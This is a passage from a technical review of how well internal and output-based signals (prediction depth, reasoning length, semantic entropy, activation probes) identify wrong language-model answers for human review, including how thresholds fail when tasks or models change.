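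Even within Chen and colleagues' data, whether more computation goes with higher accuracy depends on what counts as computation. Longer responses take more computation, because the model runs all its layers for every token, but they were usually less accurate. Length correlated positively with accuracy in only three of the 32 combinations of model and question set, all involving GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning level. Perhaps a model told to reason briefly sometimes stops too soon, and its longer responses are the ones in which it finished reasoning.

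### Depth and errors in language models

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, measured prediction depth in five language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets with a single letter, so each answer had one prediction depth. The researchers used the tuned lens to calculate the probability of each answer letter at every layer, then averaged the probability of the model's final choice at each layer, separately for right and wrong answers.

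The probability of the chosen letter stayed low through the early layers and then jumped at about the same layers for right and wrong answers. After the jump, the probability was somewhat lower for wrong answers, but an operator could see that difference in the output confidence without looking at any layers.

Kim and colleagues also calculated 85 correlations between prediction depth and wrong answers, one for each model on each version of a dataset. In their table, 81 of these (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.3, though their text gives the shares as 97% and 80%. The average correlation is about 0.23. As a rough guide, if 30% of answers are wrong and depth follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, a correlation of 0.23 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64.

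So the relationship has the same direction as in the image networks, and the signal is weak but not negligible. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether depth adds any information beyond the probability of the chosen letter, which may already contain it. They found that right and wrong answers differed more in depth on datasets where a model was more accurate, but this trend was statistically significant for only two of the five models and didn't appear in the larger ones.

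### Whether harder problems use more layers

Errors may settle late because hard problems need more layers and models also get them wrong more often. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested whether hard problems need more layers by interfering with the layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers ran a prompt through the model and recorded what each layer added to the residual stream. Then they ran it again but skipped one layer for all tokens up to a chosen point, passing that layer's input straight to the next layer. They measured how much this changed what the later layers added for tokens after that point. A layer scores highly if the model uses that layer's results later in the text.

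The depth score summarises these effects as an average layer number, weighted by importance:

depth score = Σ (layer number × importance) / Σ importance

In a four-layer network whose layers have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the depth score is 20/10, or 2. If a harder problem reversed the importances, the score would rise to 3.

Csordás and colleagues compared depth scores across the five difficulty levels of the MATH benchmark, and across questions that required chaining together different numbers of facts. They found no sign that the score rose with difficulty in either set. In another test, they replaced a token's activations at one layer with an average from other problems, to see how deep into the network the model still needed that token. In arithmetic problems, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model had solved the problem one step per group of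 layers, it would have needed the later numbers until later layers.

In the experiments, skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer, but had little effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. A high deep-thinking ratio may therefore mean that the model is adjusting probabilities in its last layers rather than working through a difficult step.

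The researchers used 20 examples for each level of difficulty, so they could have missed a small effect, and they didn't compare right and wrong answers. Small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps. Still, the results make it doubtful that the number of layers a standard language model uses is a good measure of how hard a question is for it.

### The length of the written reasoning

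Length is easier to measure than depth because an operator needs only the token count, which some providers report even when they hide the reasoning. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested length on ten datasets, with six reasoning models and the ordinary models they were trained from. In the reasoning models, answers with longer reasoning were more likely to be wrong, and the average AUROC for length was within about 0.03 of that for stated confidence. Length was a much poorer guide in the ordinary models.

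Reasoning length and stated confidence overlap only partly as signals of whether an answer is right. Among answers with the same stated confidence, those with shorter reasoning were right more often. Devic and colleagues therefore rescaled both signals to have the same average and spread and added them, which requires no labelled answers. For the four larger models, the sum beat both individual signals in 110 of 120 comparisons. Longer reasoning was still linked to error after they adjusted for problem difficulty, so the link doesn't come only from hard questions taking longer.

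Devic and colleagues attribute the signal to reasoning training, but Althoubi found it without such training. On MATH-500, response length had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 in all eight model settings. The average was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it, and Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training, had the highest value. On two multiple-choice benchmarks the range was 0.521 to 0.798, similar to what Devic and colleagues found. Althoubi concludes that the answer format matters more than the training, because response length varies more on open-ended problems. However, all three open-ended benchmarks were mathematics, so the subject could also explain the difference.

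Changing the benchmark also reduced AUROC more for length than for any other signal. Length's AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500. Length, unlike a probe, is not fitted to a benchmark, so its AUROC fell because length is a weaker sign of error on some tasks. This is partly because lucky guesses limit every signal on multiple-choice questions.

On at least one task, the relationship seems to reverse. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of cases with its shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. The correlations were all small and were statistically significant for only two models, so reasoning length would have been nearly useless for choosing which cases a human should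 review.

Written length would also tell an operator little about a model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Several answers to the same question

Most of these results mix easy and hard questions. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing responses to the same question. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 500 mathematics problems 16 times each. Among problems with both right and wrong answers, the chance that a random right response was shorter than a random wrong one was 0.715 for competition problems and 0.636 for school problems, so longer responses were more often wrong even when the question was the same.

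Length also explained the performance of a well-known confidence score. Fu and colleagues' method can score a response by its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens. In Mallappa's data, this score had AUROCs of 0.585 and 0.625. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, the AUROCs fell to 0.486 and 0.520, which is no better than guessing.

Part of the reason is that a model's confidence drifts up and down as it writes, so a longer response has more chances to drift low. Mallappa confirmed this within single responses by calculating the lowest average on the first 2,048 tokens and again on the first 6,144. On the competition problems, it fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which kept the same confidence values but removed the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

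These findings come from one small model, and only 127 of the 500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. The results for confidence were different in larger models. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters on four benchmarks. They sorted the responses into ten groups of similar length and calculated each score's AUROC within the groups. The AUROC for average token confidence fell only from 0.678 to 0.660, so most of its information about errors didn't come from length. The AUROC for total uncertainty over all tokens fell much further, from 0.696 to 0.602.

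### Adding length without adding information

Long reasoning could be a sign of error without causing it, because a model that makes a mistake may write more while trying to correct it. Braun and colleagues tested what happens to uncertainty scores when the text gets longer but nothing else changes. They gave Gemma 4 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled its reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on). They checked that the model still gave the same answer each time.

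Scores that add up uncertainty rose steadily, because each number in the count added a little. Scores that average uncertainty moved towards the value for counting, whatever the question. A score read from the activations at the end of the reasoning changed modestly and then levelled off. Ordering a queue by length would have ranked "white" as increasingly doubtful, although it was just as correct after 20,000 tokens as after none.

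The deep-thinking ratio would probably fail this test too. Counting is easy to predict, so most of the added tokens should settle early and lower the ratio. An operator who treated low ratios as suspect would then send the padded answers for review. Nobody seems to have tested this.

How uncertainty changes during a model's reasoning may be more informative than the reasoning's length. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) described each response by features such as the average uncertainty in its early, middle and late parts and how steeply uncertainty fell. Uncertainty tended to fall faster and less evenly in right answers. A classifier trained on these features reached an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen 2.5 on school mathematics, but only 0.519 for the same model on a set of logic problems.

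### How people compare

People also spend longer on hard problems, but the extra time seems to mean something different for them. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared the time people took with the length of six models' reasoning. (This is not the Wang who tested probes on financial questions.) The main test used 400 visual puzzles that require working out a rule and applying it to a grid.

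Wang separated two comparisons that a simple correlation mixes: between right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, and between puzzles that solvers usually get right and those they usually get wrong. The differences below are converted from Wang's logarithmic estimates.

| | Right attempts compared with wrong attempts at the same puzzle | Puzzles everyone solves compared with puzzles nobody solves |
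|---|---|---|
| People | about 27% longer | about 42% shorter |
| Reasoning models | about 21% shorter | about 70% shorter |

People take longer on hard puzzles and solve them less often, but on any one puzzle, the people who succeed have usually worked for longer. Some of those who fail give up early. The models' reasoning was longer in failed attempts, both across puzzles and on any one puzzle.

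The figure for models on the same puzzle needs some caution because each model tried each puzzle only once. Wang was therefore comparing different models with each other, and a weaker model that writes more could produce the same pattern. The result was also different on a set of relational reasoning problems. When Wang analysed the models separately from the people, the models' right answers had longer reasoning than their wrong ones. But each model made only five to eight errors on that set, so the estimate is fragile.

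### Choosing questions and choosing answers

The pattern in people suggests one way to reconcile the findings on depth. Perhaps models use more computation on hard questions and get more of them wrong, but when a model answers the same question several times, the answers that took more computation are more likely to be right. In an invented example, a model answers an easy question and a hard question 100 times each, and every answer gets a computation score.

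| | Computation score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, less computation | 10 | 46 of 50 |
| Easy question, more computation | 14 | 49 of 50 |
| Hard question, less computation | 20 | 15 of 50 |
| Hard question, more computation | 24 | 25 of 50 |

Someone choosing among answers to the same question should prefer the one with the higher score. Keeping only the higher-scoring half of the answers raises accuracy from 95% to 98% on the easy question and from 40% to 50% on the hard one.

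Someone choosing which cases to defer should treat a higher score as a warning. Suppose the 200 answers are separate cases and reviewers can check 100 of them. The 100 answers with the highest scores are all to the hard question and include 60 of the 65 errors. An operator who had read that more computation means better answers, and so had the 100 lowest-scoring answers reviewed, would catch only five errors.

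Chen and colleagues' experiments on choosing among answers fit one part of this explanation. Besides GPT-OSS-120B, they tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on four question sets. On three sets, voting among the half of its answers with the highest deep-thinking ratios was 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than voting among all of them. On the fourth, the two methods were equally accurate. Kim and colleagues' weak correlations fit the other part, since each model gave one answer per question and the answers that settled late were wrong slightly more often.

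But the explanation doesn't work for length, because Mallappa found that longer responses were worse even among answers to the same question. It may not work for the deep-thinking ratio either. Chen and colleagues sorted the sampled responses into five groups by ratio, but they don't say that they did this separately for each question. If they pooled the questions, the example predicts a negative correlation with accuracy, but they found a positive one. In that case, harder questions probably don't have higher ratios, which would fit Csordás and colleagues' finding that models don't use deeper layers for harder problems. The results would then conflict with those for prediction depth because prediction depth is the layer at which a single answer letter becomes the top prediction, while the deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens in a long response that settle late.

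To find out which account is right, a researcher could collect repeated answers from a model to a wide range of easy and hard questions. They would calculate the average ratio over all the responses to each question and test whether questions with higher averages have more errors. They would then compare right and wrong responses to the same question, as Mallappa did for length. If the proposed reconciliation is correct, questions with higher average ratios will have more errors, but right answers to a given question will have higher ratios than wrong ones. Any other result would rule it out for that model and set of questions. Repeating the analysis with length and with the prediction depth of the final answer would show whether the direction of the relationship also depends on the measure.

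That analysis wouldn't show whether extra computation improves an answer. To test that, Wang proposes giving a model the same problems many times with randomly assigned limits on how much it can write. If accuracy rises with the limit even though the longest responses are still the least accurate, length reflects the difficulty of the problem and the extra reasoning helps. An operator could then let the model continue on some difficult cases before passing them to a person. If accuracy stops rising, sending those cases to a person sooner would save computation without reducing accuracy.

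An operator can use one of these measures without waiting for the explanation, because a modest number of labelled answers from the task can show whether a higher value means an answer is more or less likely to be right. With 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, a measure whose true AUROC is 0.64 would appear to point the wrong way only about 1% of the time. If the true AUROC is 0.55, this would happen about 20% of the time, but a signal that weak would be little help in choosing which answers to review.

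## Do activations tell us anything the output does not?

An internal signal can rank errors well and still be useless to an operator who already has output confidence. A model computes its output probabilities from its activations, so a probe can reach a high AUROC just by reconstructing them. Suppose confidence and a probe each have an AUROC of 0.80. If both rank the answers in the same order, the operator gains nothing by combining them. A combination can do better than either alone if the probe detects errors that confidence misses, even if the probe's AUROC is only 0.70.

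Researchers have two ways to tell these cases apart. One is a partial correlation, which measures how closely the probe's score tracks errors after removing the part of each that confidence can predict. With a single measure of confidence, the formula is

partial correlation = (r(P,E) − r(P,C) × r(C,E)) / √((1 − r(P,C)²) × (1 − r(C,E)²))

Here P is the probe's score, E is error, C is the model's lack of confidence, and r is the ordinary correlation between two of them. Suppose the probe's correlation with error is 0.5. If lack of confidence has a correlation of 0.7 with both the probe and error, the partial correlation is only 0.02, so the probe adds almost no information about error beyond what confidence provides. If those two correlations are 0.4 instead, the partial correlation is 0.40, so most of the probe's correlation with error remains after accounting for confidence.

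The other way is to train one classifier on all the available output information and a second on the same information plus the activations. The difference in AUROC is the incremental value of the activations. It measures how much they improve the ranking, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. In both tests, if the researchers leave out useful output information, such as agreement among repeated answers, the activations may get credit for it.

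### Removing confidence from a probe's signal

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, calculated partial correlations between probe outputs and prediction errors for 14 language models as they predicted Wikipedia text one token at a time. Each probe read the residual stream at one layer. Carmichael measured error by the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the actual next token, and controlled for the highest probability the model gave any token and for the size of the activations.

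On average, these controls removed 60.3% of the correlation between the probe's score and the loss (range 43.8% to 75.8%). In the smallest version of GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Carmichael trained the probes to predict only the part of the loss that the controls do not explain, so an ordinary probe might overlap with confidence even more.

The highest token probability is also an incomplete summary of the output. If a model gives one token 60%, the highest probability is the same whether the other 40% goes to a single token or is spread over thousands. When Carmichael also controlled for entropy, which distinguishes these cases, GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.211. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell from 0.240 to 0.103. Qwen's correlation was 0.650 before any controls, so simple measures of the output and the size of the activations account for about 84% of it.

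The remaining correlation seems to be real, since probes trained on randomly shuffled labels had an average partial correlation of only 0.014 in GPT-2. Carmichael also trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations. After adding its predictions to the two original controls, GPT-2's partial correlation was still 0.140. GPT-2's middle layers therefore contain some information about the loss that this network could not recover from the last layer.

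Simple statistics of the activations did much worse than trained probes. Carmichael tested four at a single layer of GPT-2: the length of the activation vector, the sum of its squared values, the share of active values, and the entropy of the activations. Their partial correlations ranged from −0.110 to −0.002, compared with 0.282 for a trained probe at the same layer. However, two were bound to be near zero, because the length of the vector was one of the controls and the sum of squares is that length squared, so it ranks the tokens in the same order.

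Carmichael didn't test settling depth, prediction depth or any other statistic that compares layers. So the result is a reason for caution about hand-designed measures in general, but it doesn't show whether computation measures provide any information beyond output confidence.

### Models that lose the signal

In some models, the signal almost disappeared after the controls. Carmichael considers it lost when the partial correlation is 0.15 or less. The correlation was 0.286 in Llama 3.2 1B, but only 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B. Searching every layer didn't help, and a more complex probe raised the 3B model's correlation only slightly.

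Carmichael looked for the cause in Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same data with nearly the same method. The three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) had correlations of 0.100 to 0.106. The other six models, some smaller and some larger, had correlations of 0.208 to 0.382.

The signal was present early in training and then disappeared. In one of the three models, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the correlation fell from 0.314 after 1,000 training steps to 0.106 at the end, although the model had become much better at predicting text. A 1-billion-parameter model with 16 layers and 8 heads also lost the signal partway through training, but recovered it and finished at 0.246.

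Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether the signal survives a given kind of training. The evidence is weak, because the three Pythia models represent only one combination of layers and heads, and two of them differ only in whether the training data included duplicates. Architecture alone also can't explain the results in other families. Mistral 7B has the same width and number of layers and heads as Llama 3.1 8B, but its correlation was 0.313. An operator therefore can't tell from a model's published dimensions whether a probe will work.

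### Errors that only the probe flags

Carmichael then used the Wikipedia-trained probes, without retraining them, to look for wrong answers from three models on a reading comprehension test, a medical exam and TruthfulQA. For each combination of model and task, Carmichael flagged the 20% of answers with the worst probe scores and, separately, the 20% with the lowest confidence. In seven of the nine combinations, the probe flagged 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors that confidence did not. In the other two, both involving Phi-3 Mini, it flagged 6.6% and 4.1%.

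These numbers sound like a good reason to add a probe, but choosing answers at random might do as well. If confidence catches a share R of the errors, a random 20% of the answers will contain, on average, a further

0.2 × (1 − R)

of the errors. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, Carmichael calculates that a random ranking would find 13.0% of errors that confidence misses, compared with 14.9% for the probe. Carmichael didn't do this calculation for the question-answering tasks. On the medical exam, Qwen 2.5 7B got about 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the probe alone flagged about 54 of these errors. If the 200 least confident answers contained 130 errors, picking another 200 at random from all the answers would also have added about 54.

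Catching the extra errors also requires more reviews. Reviewing every answer that either signal flags could mean checking up to 40% of the answers, and an operator with that much time could instead check more of the low-confidence ones. At every flag rate, answers flagged for low confidence were wrong more often than answers flagged for bad probe scores, so replacing confidence with this probe would have caught fewer errors.

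Carmichael's probes did worst when a model confidently repeated a common falsehood, which is where operators most need another signal. Their AUROCs on these errors were 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556. Wang's probe did much better on confident errors about company finances, but Wang trained it on right and wrong answers to similar questions, while Carmichael's probes had learned only to predict the loss on Wikipedia text.

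### Adding activations to a full description of the output

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested whether activations improve AUROC when the comparison already uses nearly everything an operator can observe. They divided this information into five blocks:

- the answer itself, such as the option letter
- its surface form, such as its length
- its text
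- signals from generating it, including token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers
- the question

They trained a classifier on each of the five blocks and another to combine their scores. To add the activations, they gave the combining classifier a probe's score as a sixth input. They trained the combining classifier on scores for answers that the other classifiers had not been trained on, so that it wouldn't give too much weight to a block whose classifier had memorized its training examples.

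Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each did two cybersecurity tasks. One was open recall, in which the model read the description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalog number. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that isn't in the catalog. The other task was a multiple-choice test. The table gives the AUROCs. For both tasks, the output information includes the full text of the response.

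| Task and model | Output only | Probe only | Output and probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The probe was much better at finding errors in open recall than in multiple choice, but it added far less to the output information, which already left little room for improvement. A made-up catalog number is wrong wherever it appears, so a classifier that has seen the number in training can recognize it in a new answer. For Qwen, the catalog number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, and all the output information together gave 0.989, so even a perfect probe could have added only 0.011. An operator wouldn't need a probe for this task anyway, because they could look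 up whether the number exists.

The gains look more similar as a share of the possible improvement. Adding the probe closed about 14% of the gap to a perfect AUROC in open recall and 16% to 17% in multiple choice.

Li and colleagues also showed that comparing activations with a weak output-only baseline can greatly exaggerate their value. When they removed token probabilities, agreement and the other generation signals, the output-only AUROC for Qwen on multiple choice fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from adding activations rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined detector got worse. Many comparisons between probes and a single output score probably exaggerate the gain too, but by less.

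In the same experiment, without the generation signals, the output information was mostly the text of the question and answer, and it was barely better than guessing. The probe reached 0.829 on the same answers, so it wasn't just detecting words that are common in difficult questions. For both models, the probe also slightly outperformed all the output information, even though this included agreement among six answers. An operator who can't generate six answers per question could get similar results from a single answer and a probe.

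The gain depends on the probe used to read the activations. For Qwen on multiple-choice questions, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network cut the gain from 0.029 to 0.005, which is within the margin of error of zero. A small gain may therefore mean that the probe was badly suited to the data.

Llama-3.1-8B had the larger gain on multiple choice, although it is one of the models in which Carmichael found almost no remaining signal. The two results may be compatible, because Carmichael tested the base model, which has no assistant training, and measured loss on Wikipedia tokens instead of wrong answers. A direct test on wrong answers is more relevant to deferral, so an operator shouldn't rule out a model because Carmichael found little signal in it.

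### Semantic entropy and probes

Agreement among repeated answers is one of the strongest output signals. Semantic entropy measures it after a smaller language model has grouped the answers by meaning. If sᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ sᵢ log₂ sᵢ

If ten answers all mean "Paris", the semantic entropy is 0. If seven mean "Paris" and three mean "Lyon", it is 0.88, and if all ten have different meanings, it is 3.32. Higher values suggest that the model is unsure.

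*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with two kinds of probe. Both use the model's activations from just before it starts to answer. A semantic entropy probe predicts whether semantic entropy will be high, which avoids having to sample and compare ten answers. A correctness probe predicts whether the answer will be right.

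The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general knowledge questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and medical exam questions (MedicalQA). The table shows how much higher the error rate was than with a perfect ranking, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower values are better. The last column combines semantic entropy with the correctness probe.

| Task and model | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe | Entropy and correctness probe |
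|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.045 | 0.119 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.094 | 0.141 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma | 0.170 | 0.123 | 0.161 | 0.138 |
| TriviaQA, Ministral | 0.066 | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.073 |
| BioASQ, Llama | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.237 | 0.184 |
| BioASQ, Qwen | 0.210 | 0.260 | 0.201 | 0.202 |
| BioASQ, Gemma | 0.152 | 0.142 | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| BioASQ, Ministral | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.146 | 0.114 |
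| MedicalQA, Llama | 0.210 | 0.266 | 0.242 | 0.236 |
| MedicalQA, Qwen | 0.248 | 0.265 | 0.249 | 0.243 |
| MedicalQA, Gemma | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.144 |
| MedicalQA, Ministral | 0.161 | 0.337 | 0.303 | 0.271 |

Semantic entropy alone beat the correctness probe in eight of the 12 comparisons and the semantic entropy probe in ten. Combining it with the correctness probe improved on semantic entropy alone in seven comparisons, which were all three tasks for Qwen and Gemma but only BioASQ for Ministral. The combination made results worse on all three tasks for Llama. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

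When combining the two signals helps, they often detect different errors. For Gemma on TriviaQA, semantic entropy and the correctness probe both had an AUROC of 0.752, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.34. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.785.

For Qwen on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, and the correctness probe gave many of the wrong ones a higher risk score. Such ties can set a floor on the error rate, because no entropy threshold can separate the tied answers. Phillips and colleagues found such a floor for Ministral on BioASQ, where semantic entropy alone could not bring the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly all the answers, but semantic entropy combined with the probe could.

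The losses may be due more to how the signals were combined than to the activations. A classifier could always give the probe zero weight, so a well-fitted combination should rarely do much worse than semantic entropy alone. But for Ministral on MedicalQA, adding the probe raised the excess error from 0.161 to 0.271. Phillips and colleagues trained the combining classifier on the same questions as the probe. Probes are usually more accurate on the questions they were trained on, so the classifier probably gave this one too much weight. The researchers acknowledge the bias but consider it mild. Li and colleagues' method avoids it.

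The correctness probe, the semantic entropy probe and average token log-probability each need only one answer, so they take far less computation than semantic entropy. The correctness probe had a lower excess error than average token log-probability in nine of the 12 comparisons, and a lower one than the semantic entropy probe in eight. But it has to be trained on answers marked right or wrong, and Phillips and colleagues used a language model to mark them.

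### Test sets that make detectors look better

Some test sets make detectors look more accurate than they are. Researchers often run prewritten right and wrong answers through a model instead of letting it write its own, a procedure called teacher forcing. The right and wrong answers may differ in style or source, and a detector can learn those differences without learning anything about the model's own mistakes.

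*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that teacher forcing inflated AUROC by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used datasets. An inflation of 0.43 could make a detector with a true AUROC of 0.52 appear to score 0.95. After the researchers controlled for this, most established detectors were close to chance. Two probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on the harder RAGTruth dataset.

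Li et al. and Phillips et al. had the models write their own answers, which avoids this problem. Other shortcuts remain possible, such as the repeated catalog numbers in the open recall task. The incremental test partly protects against these because the output-only classifier can use many of the same shortcuts. Wang's comparison on financial questions has less protection because its output scores didn't include the question text. Some of that probe's lead might disappear if the output-only classifier could also learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

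### When the gain changes who reviews what

An extra signal helps with a fixed review budget only when it replaces right answers in the review pile with wrong ones. Gulati and Wunder's formula gives a rough idea of how often this happens. If p is the model's error rate, adding a signal changes the average error recall by

(1 − p) × gain in AUROC

On the multiple-choice test, Qwen got 182 of every 1,000 questions wrong. A gain of 0.0277 means the activations would catch about four more of those errors, averaged over every possible budget. For Llama, they would catch about six more of 188. In open recall, they would catch roughly one more error in every 7,000 to 9,000 answers. The benefit at a particular budget could be larger or smaller.

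A probe that catches four extra errors per 1,000 answers is easier to justify if the operator already has labelled answers. Li and colleagues trained on about 1,400 labelled multiple-choice answers at a time. Suppose labelling or reviewing an answer costs a tenth as much as an error. Labels collected only for the probe would then cost as much as 140 errors, and the operator would recover that cost after about 35,000 decisions if reviewers corrected every extra error. An operator who already has labels for combining the output scores could add the probe at almost no extra cost.

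A probe is more likely to change decisions when a model often repeats the same wrong answer across samples. In Saketos and colleagues' medical experiment, answers on which all 20 samples agreed were still wrong 21% of the time. If the hospital's error limit were 10%, it could not use agreement alone to choose which of those answers to release. A probe that ranked the unanimous answers even moderately well could let the hospital release some of them without review.

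An operator can test this on a few hundred held-out answers by choosing which ones to review twice, once using all the output scores and once using those scores plus the probe, with the same number of answers in each review pile. The gain depends only on the answers that appear in one pile but not the other. If adding the probe replaces 40 answers, and 14 of the new ones are wrong compared with 8 of the ones they replaced, the pile contains six more errors for the same amount of reviewing.

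## Do internal signals keep working on new tasks and under changed conditions?

A test on held-out answers shows how well a signal works on similar answers. In practice, the operator sets a threshold on past cases and applies it to new ones, which may involve a different task, longer documents or an updated model. If the signal stops working after such a change, reviewers get the wrong cases, and the operator may not notice because nobody checks the answers the system releases.

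### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

A change in conditions can worsen a signal's ranking of answers, so that wrong answers no longer look more suspect than right ones. It can also shift the scores without changing the ranking, so that the old threshold no longer gives the intended error rate.

Suppose a probe gives each of 1,000 answers a risk score, and the operator sends every answer above 0.6 to reviewers.

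| Risk score | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 20 |
| Below 0.6 | 800 | 30 |

Reviewers get 200 answers, and the error rate among the other 800 is 3.75%. If an update to the model lowered every score by 0.1 and changed nothing else, AUROC would stay the same because the answers would keep their order. But only 100 answers would exceed the threshold, and the error rate among the 900 unreviewed answers would be 5.6%. An operator who always reviewed the 200 highest-scoring answers would avoid this problem, unless the scores moved more for some kinds of cases than for others.

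Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured such changes in probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In ten of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these comparisons, so checking AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem.

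Thresholds on output confidence can also fail when the prompt changes. Salem and colleagues set one for Qwen3-4B on science questions, with an error limit of 10%. The error rate among released answers was 7.3% with the original prompt, but 20.3% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Resetting the threshold using answers to the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the system then released only 36% of its answers instead of 67%.

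A threshold can also fail when errors become rarer or more common. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect unsupported claims in a model's text by reading the activations of a second model, the observer. The scores were well calibrated on the whole test set, where the error rate was 34.9%, but not on parts of it with different error rates. For example, if a score of 50% is accurate at the 34.9% rate, it means only a 17% chance of error when the rate falls to 10%, assuming supported and unsupported claims each keep the same distribution of scores.

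### Predicting errors from the question alone

A probe that reads only the question could let an operator defer a case before spending any computation on an answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether such probes carry over to new subjects, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to get right and wrong. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

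w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

A new question's score is the position of its activations along this direction.

The researchers trained the probes on TriviaQA's general knowledge questions and tested them on five other question sets without retraining. They compared the probes with the confidence each model stated in advance and with a classifier that used only the text of the question. The AUROCs below are averaged over the six models.

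| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the question text predicted errors slightly better than the activation probe did. But the probe was clearly better on most of the new subjects, so it had learned more than which trivia topics are hard.

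The trivia probe failed on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps to solve. Its AUROC there stayed near chance no matter how many trivia questions it was trained on. On the factual sets, 160 trivia questions were enough for good results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of about 48,500. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the activations contain relevant information that the trivia probe doesn't pick up.

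The study didn't compare the probe with token probabilities or agreement, which an operator could use after waiting for the answer. Neither the probe nor stated confidence was much use on GSM8K. Outside GSM8K, stated confidence did better than the probe in one case, the largest model's arithmetic (AUROC 0.913 compared with 0.835).

### What a probe carries over

On some new tasks, a probe ranks answers backwards. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 (0.5 is chance) on HaluEval, another dataset for testing whether detectors can spot false answers. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA one. Training on three datasets together helped, raising the AUROC for Qwen2-7B on two unfamiliar datasets by 0.31 and 0.28. Training on only two datasets may not be enough, since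 in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), probes trained on two sets of questions didn't work reliably on a third.

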